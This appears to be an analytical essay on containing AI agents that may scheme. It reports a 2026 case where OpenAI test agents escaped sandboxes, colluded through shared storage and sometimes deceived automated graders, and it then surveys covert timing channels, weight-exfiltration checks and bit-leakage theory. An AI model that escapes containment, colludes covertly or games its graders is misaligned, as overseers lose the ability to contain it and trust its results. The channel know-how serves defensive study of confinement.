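None of this required a hidden aim. OpenAI attributes the conduct to models that had learned to seek high scores by unintended means and rarely gave up. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A scheming model of similar ability could have used the same routes and would have had more reason to hide it.

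The incident is also relevant to Drexler's argument that designers can keep copies of a model from colluding by restricting their communication. These agents were working on independent tasks, but they set up their own way to communicate when they found shared storage. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool. If so, training agents to work together with authorisation may also make it harder to stop them communicating without it.

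In August, after the July incident, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and bars such code from reaching the internet even indirectly. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

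OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and it did receive an alert in June, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the improved monitoring.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before they execute, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent tests in its own sandboxes and found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox's boundary to reach forbidden outside systems.

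Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models must now keep cybersecurity tests offline by default and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. In prompts, they must tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming it has no connection. Testers should confirm that every task has a solution, because agents tend to look for other routes when they can't complete a task as intended. For the same reason, the company with the complaint records could easily let step B answer "unclear" when the extract doesn't settle a question.

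### The European Commission's response

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2. On September 1 it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the AI sector, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

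Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, but the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

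### Timing on a shared processor

The incidents of 2026 involved open connections, shared storage and software flaws. A processor can also carry information between sandboxes, even when all the software running on it works correctly. It keeps recently used data in caches, which are small and much faster than main memory. If steps A and C share a processor, A's work changes what the caches hold, which can change how long C's code takes to run.

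Time protection is designed to prevent the timing differences that fuzzy time made harder to measure. In 2019, Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser described a version for seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code.

Their design groups programs into security domains, which could be steps A, B and C. The kernel divides the larger caches among the domains by giving each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache. It can't divide the smaller caches and the branch predictors inside each processor core, so it clears them whenever it switches domains. The clearing time can depend on what the last program did, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before it starts the next one. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because using shared kernel code would leave traces in the caches too.

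In tests on Intel and Arm processors, these measures slowed a set of demanding parallel programs by a few per cent on average. The slowdown depends on how often the kernel switches domains and how much each program needs the cache space it has lost. Some channels remained because the researchers couldn't fully reset the Intel processor, and neither processor could divide the connection between its cores and main memory. A cautious operator would therefore run only one domain at a time across all the cores, much as designers of older multiprocessor systems ran programs of one security level at a time.

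The proofs cover less than the design. In 2009 the seL4 team proved that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires, and in 2013 it proved a form of noninterference that covers storage channels but not timing channels. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked definition of time protection and proved that a generic model of an operating system satisfies it. Their result shows such proofs are feasible, but it doesn't cover seL4's actual code. It also assumes that the operating system can divide or reset every part of the hardware that affects timing, and processor manufacturers seldom document enough to confirm this.

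In an agent workflow, time protection could separate the sandboxes and the orchestrating program. But the language model usually runs on graphics processors or similar chips, often in another company's data centre, and neither the seL4 measurements nor the proofs cover those chips.

### Separate machines and fixed response times

Giving each step its own machine is a simpler way to stop the steps from sharing a processor. The three steps in the complaints workflow run one after another, so if they take equally long, each machine sits idle two-thirds of the time. That waste is small for a yearly report but would be large for a business that runs thousands of agents. Separating the model calls as well would require dedicated hardware for each step's copy of the model, which costs far more than three ordinary computers.

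Separate machines also don't help if the steps still share a service. OpenAI's agents could have left messages in the package service even if every run had used its own computer. The company should first install the packages that A and B need, then disconnect both machines from everything except the orchestrating program and the model.

Fixed response times address a different leak, in which a model conveys information through the time at which its message arrives. Suppose a step usually takes 40 seconds but can take up to five minutes. If the orchestrating program always releases the result after five minutes, three consecutive steps take 15 minutes instead of the usual two minutes. That delay wouldn't matter much for a yearly report, but it would for customers waiting for a live answer. The program also needs a default answer to release when a reply is late, as in L3M.

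The complaints workflow could use both measures at modest cost. Together they would prevent timing leaks between the steps' own machines and hide how long each reply took. They wouldn't remove any channels inside the model provider's servers, so a company that needs to rule those out has to run the model itself.

### The case for an untrusted model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should enforce security around the model, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. Training models to resist manipulation helps, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past it, first in image classifiers and later in language models. The position paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control the flow of information in each.

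According to the position paper, OpenAI's containment was incomplete, so the incident doesn't prove that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any container. The network rules didn't cover requests that the package service made for the agents, the service's storage connected runs that should have been separate, and the agents obtained far more access than they needed to install packages.

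That is fair, but it's much easier to identify the broken principle afterwards than to find the gap beforehand. OpenAI had sandboxes and network controls. It spent two days closing the gaps it knew about, and agents found another within a day or so of the tests resuming. The case for containment is stronger for a small, fixed workflow like the one for complaints, where the company can remove services altogether, than for a research environment that has to support many kinds of work.

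A more persuasive argument is that if the company removes one of step A's permissions, every action the policy already blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcing code still works. Retraining a model offers no comparable assurance, because correcting one behaviour may alter others.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) also favour limits built into the system over instructions to the model. Their survey sorts failures by where isolation first breaks: between an agent and its users, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents, or the outside environment. They found fairly mature tests for attacks from users and from hostile outside content, but less systematic work on isolating agents from one another or recovering after an attack has corrupted stored data. The OpenAI incident involved both of these less-studied problems.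 The survey has no separate category for the processor, where a timing channel would arise.

The position paper's guarantees require a trusted computing base that works correctly and a monitor that checks every relevant action. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult when containment relies on large, general-purpose services. Its requirements apply to misaligned models as well, but they don't aim to make models honest. Its eleven main cases all involve outside attackers, so they provide little direct evidence about scheming models.

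It also leaves open how to write the policy. A company may want a rule against sharing sensitive data, but the enforcing code needs an exact definition of "sensitive", and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a formal rule matches what people meant. Even a perfect monitor would therefore let a harmful report be published if the company's policy allowed it.

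## Why a limit in bits may not limit harm

A limit in bits covers everything that leaves, so the company doesn't have to define "sensitive". But it protects large secrets better than small ones. At 1 bit per second, roughly the rate that the Orange Book accepted in most settings, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to send, while whether a particular customer is ill would take one second.

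### Protecting model weights by counting bits

Weights are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets, since a thief can use them to run the model without paying to train it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out controls for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to withstand most attacks by the most capable organisations. Its guidance includes hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Developers would set the cap according to the model's size, and the cap would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. The standard requires other controls if the model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

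A public AI service has to send far more than 1 bit per second. Its data centres may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and an intruder could try to hide parts of the model's weights in ordinary replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

In the assumed attack, the intruder fully controls the server that runs the model and can alter any reply. An accomplice outside chooses the requests and the settings. The company still has a secure log of every request, reply and seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). It also has a separate verification server that the intruder hasn't reached, and the intruder can't predict which replies that server will check. The replies are assumed to be the only way out, which excludes timing and other side channels.

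A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Once the request and the seed are fixed, the model can usually write only one next token, though the way hardware rounds numbers occasionally changes which one. The verification server runs a random sample of the logged replies through a trusted copy of the model and looks for tokens the model was unlikely to have produced. This takes less computation than writing the replies again, because the model can check all the tokens of a finished text at once.

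An intruder who wants to avoid an alarm can send only replies that would pass the check. As with a fixed list of answers, counting those replies gives the bound. If K replies would pass, the intruder's chance of getting n random secret bits to the accomplice exceeds the chance of a blind guess by at most

(K − 1) / 2ⁿ

To estimate the limit in practice, the researchers count the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, a reply can carry at most

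Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing to the total.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an intruder could send undetected to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is under 1% according to the paper's abstract and 0.01% according to its list of contributions.

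The attacker might do better than these figures suggest. The test prompts were ordinary, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more could leak if the accomplice chose prompts to increase the leak. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller before sending them, which would cut 200 days to between 2 and 12.5 days. Even so, a company that expects to notice an intruder within a day or two benefits from the delay.

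The same check would do almost nothing to protect the complaint records. Half a per cent of 1,000 gigabytes is 5 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a model could leak all 1,000 one-page complaint forms in under a minute.

The check also wouldn't catch a scheming step B, because it detects text that the model didn't write, and the model would have written B's leak. The trusted copy would have the same weights and seed, so the check wouldn't flag B's message. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude a similar case, in which a model reveals its own weights, treating it as intended behaviour.

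### The strategic confinement argument

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that a limit on leaked bits may not limit harm when the sender is an intelligent agent. He starts with Lampson's example of a customer, a service and a bill, then adds assumptions one at a time.

His first assumption is that some capacity to leak information remains. A complicated proprietary program produces the customer's bill, so she can't write it herself and can judge only whether the amount looks plausible. She therefore can't use Lampson's masking and has to fall back on limiting how many bits the bill can leak.

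He then assumes that the service and its owner are strategic, meaning they can reason about what to send and how the other will understand it. In his view, nothing makes an ordinary program leak a customer's credit score rather than some arbitrary part of her record. A strategic sender can work out which fact would do the most damage and use all the remaining capacity to leak it.

The argument also works only if some fact takes few bits to state and would do a lot of damage if leaked. Schroeder de Witt's examples include whether someone has a particular diagnosis, is likely to default on a loan or belongs to a protected category.

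Finally, a bare "yes" is useless to a receiver who doesn't know which question it answers, and explaining the question would normally take many more bits. Schroeder de Witt assumes that shared knowledge of the world makes this explanation unnecessary, because some facts stand out as the obvious ones to report. Converging on the same facts may be especially easy for copies of one model.

If all these assumptions hold, the limit in bits is still correct, but one bit may do as much harm as the whole record.

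Schroeder de Witt accepts that this partly resembles ordinary data compression, in which the sender and receiver share a codebook, and notes that classical limits on capacity already account for any code. His concern is that the sender chooses which information to preserve based on the harm that information will do.

His contrast with ordinary programs seems overstated, though. The owner of Lampson's service might want the data and could have decided in advance which fact the program should leak. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center also discussed a session key, a valuable secret that even a very slow channel can leak. A language model adds a new difficulty because it can choose which fact to leak after reading the records, without anyone programming the choice beforehand.

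### How much ten bits can do

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiments. He cites studies by others in which language models settled on the same choices in coordination games, and describes some of this evidence as preliminary. None of these studies measured how much harm a model could do with a few bits about a confidential record.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measurement for harmless knowledge. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming, then asked ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 answered. The aim was partly defensive. A developer could let its most capable model send out only yes-or-no answers and have a weaker model write the full replies, which would leave very little capacity for stealing the stronger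 model's weights.

Haiku had failed some problems that Opus had solved. After ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Opus's full replies would have taken thousands of bits.

Much of the improvement had nothing to do with Opus, however. In a control test, Haiku answered its own questions:

| Benchmark | Solved with Opus's answers | Solved with Haiku's own answers |
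|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Algebra problems | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Short Python programs | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a few bits can transfer a skill. A damaging fact is easier to transfer than a skill, because the receiver doesn't have to learn how to do anything.

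### Three conditions that would restore the link

According to Schroeder de Witt, a low limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

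The company can't establish the first condition for a model it suspects of scheming. The second condition also seems unlikely to hold, because almost anybody would guess that an illness or a debt is worth reporting. Schroeder de Witt himself says it is far from clear what tools could control common knowledge.

That leaves the third condition, which the company can calculate. It is easy to meet when harm requires leaking many bits, as with model weights. But for a yes-or-no fact where both answers are equally likely, the total capacity has to stay below 1 bit for as long as the fact matters.

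Even that limit isn't strict enough. A one-bit message that noise flips 11% of the time has a capacity of only half a bit, well below the entropy of the fact. But someone who believes the message will be right 89% of the time, which is accurate enough for an employer or a blackmailer to act on. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter standard that allows the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact. A company should use that standard. He points out that, with a strategic sender, meeting it amounts to removing the channel.

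### Measuring leaks by what an adversary gains

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, who measure how much programs leak, had already separated leakage from harm. One of their measures is min-entropy leakage, which Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009 and which gave the figure of 125 bits for the leaky 128-bit key. For a secret S and a reply R, it compares two probabilities:

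V = max_s p(s)

V′ = Σ_r max_s p(s, r)

V is the probability of the most likely secret. V′ is the average chance that an adversary's best guess is correct after seeing the reply. The leakage is log₂(V′ / V). For example, if eight secrets are equally likely and the reply rules out half of them, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the leakage is 1 bit.

An adversary may gain something without guessing the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the analyst specify a gain function, g(w, s), which is what the adversary gains from guess w when the secret is s. It can reward a guess that is nearly right, or a correct guess about part of the secret or one of its properties, such as whether a customer is ill. Without a reply, the best expected gain is

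V_g = max_w Σ_s p(s) g(w, s)

The measured leakage can depend heavily on the gain function. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a cancer test for a group in which 1 person in 125 has the disease. The test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, so a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. "No cancer" remains the best guess whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if correctly identifying a person with cancer is worth 124 times as much to the adversary as correctly identifying a person without it, the test multiplies the adversary's expected gain by 1.83.

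### A limit that holds for every target

The 2012 work also includes what Mestel calls the "miracle" theorem, which extends the limit on guessing a whole secret to every non-negative gain function. A reply with k possible values can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most k, whatever the prior probabilities.

The limit is easy to check. For a particular reply r and any guess w, the contribution to the adversary's expected gain is

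Σ_s p(s) p(r|s) g(w, s) ≤ Σ_s p(s) g(w, s) ≤ V_g

The first inequality holds because p(r|s) is a probability and can't exceed 1. The second holds because V_g is the most any guess can achieve without a reply. Each of the k possible replies contributes at most V_g, so the total is at most k·V_g.

The theorem covers every target at once, so strategic agents can't get past the limit by choosing the most damaging one. This weakens one of Schroeder de Witt's distinctions. He argues that in quantitative information flow an analyst sets the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents choose the most damaging target themselves.

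Alvim and colleagues proved that a channel's capacity limits what the channel can reveal even about a secret outside the data, whatever correlations anyone may find later. For example, somebody may discover that a customer's favourite dish predicts a disease, but a channel carrying data about the dish still can't reveal more about the disease than its capacity allows.

So there is a limit on harm of this kind, but its value depends on how well the adversary could do without any message. If a yes-or-no fact is equally likely to be true or false, a blind guess is right half the time, and a yes-or-no reply can double that chance to certainty. The table applies the limit to two of the fixed-answer messages described earlier, a choice of four words and a report that answers ten questions with three options each, assuming that all possible values of each secret are equally likely.

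| Secret | Chance of guessing it beforehand | Highest chance after a four-way answer | Highest chance after a ten-question report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular customer is ill | 1 in 2 | Certain | Certain |
| Which of 1,000 customers wrote a certain complaint | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | Certain |
| A 64-bit key | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The key stays safe after either message, even if the sender is strategic and the receiver knows exactly what to expect, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the customer's illness.

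### When a ratio gives the wrong picture

Two leaks can increase an adversary's chance of success by the same ratio and do very different amounts of harm. Alvim and colleagues imagine 1,000 users with random ten-bit passwords, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. This multiplies an adversary's chance of guessing the whole list by 1,024, from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. The chance of naming a user and correctly guessing that user's password grows by the same factor, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

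They therefore also study the difference between the attacker's expected gain before and after the leak. This difference is negligible for the whole list and about 0.999 for the single password. It is also the more natural measure when the gain is money, because an attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack.

The multiplicative limit has another gap, which matters for personal records. It applies only if gains are never negative, but people often lose by acting on a wrong guess. Suppose 1% of an insurer's applicants have a certain illness. The insurer saves $10,000 by refusing an applicant who has it and loses $1,000 by refusing one who doesn't. If it knows nothing about individual applicants, refusing one costs an average of $890, so it accepts everyone and gains nothing.

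Now suppose the insurer receives one reliable bit about each applicant. It refuses exactly those who are ill and gains an average of $100 per applicant. Without the bit it gains nothing, and no multiple of zero equals 100, so the factor of two doesn't apply. Because of that one bit, applicants who are ill are refused insurance they would otherwise have had. Yet whether an applicant is ill has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because nearly all applicants are healthy.

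Schroeder de Witt's conclusion therefore holds up well for small facts about people. Rare conditions can be especially exposed because a little information is enough to make acting on them worthwhile. The conclusion doesn't hold for long random keys or model weights, as his third condition allows.

### Which secrets a suspect model may read

A company that suspects its model of scheming can use the size of a secret to decide whether the model may see it. A low limit in bits gives good protection to model weights, large databases as a whole, and long keys that the company replaces often, but individual database entries may still be exposed. Before giving a step access to any secret, the company should work out how much an outsider would need to learn to cause harm, and how long the harm would remain possible.

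Short, lasting and damaging facts about identifiable people should stay out of the model's context if the task can be done without them. Step A can count late deliveries without information about who wrote the complaints. Ordinary software can remove names, account numbers and medical fields from the forms before they reach A. The orchestrating program can also leave out whole categories of complaints that are irrelevant to the report.

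Withholding the diagnoses from step A would protect customers more than a modest reduction in capacity. The ten-question report has room for 15 yes-or-no facts. If step A read the customers' names and diagnoses, those could be facts about 15 named people. Cutting the report to five questions would still leave room for seven facts. If step A never received the diagnoses, it couldn't leak them in a message of any length, unless the model could infer them from something else in the forms.

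Free text is the weak point, because a customer may mention an illness or an address anywhere in a complaint. The company could have people edit the forms, or use a model it trusts more than the one running the workflow. Schroeder de Witt expects more capable models to make strategic confinement harder. He reasons that better planning helps the sender, while better tools for the defender mostly improve monitoring and reduce the channel's capacity. He doesn't consider that a more capable defender could also get better at finding and removing damaging facts before the suspect model starts work.

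Some tasks can't be done without producing damaging information. A model that assesses loan applications has to estimate whether each applicant is likely to default, and that answer is sensitive even when it is shortened to yes or no. The company can still send the answer only to the staff who decide on the loan, and keep anything derived from the application out of steps with internet access.
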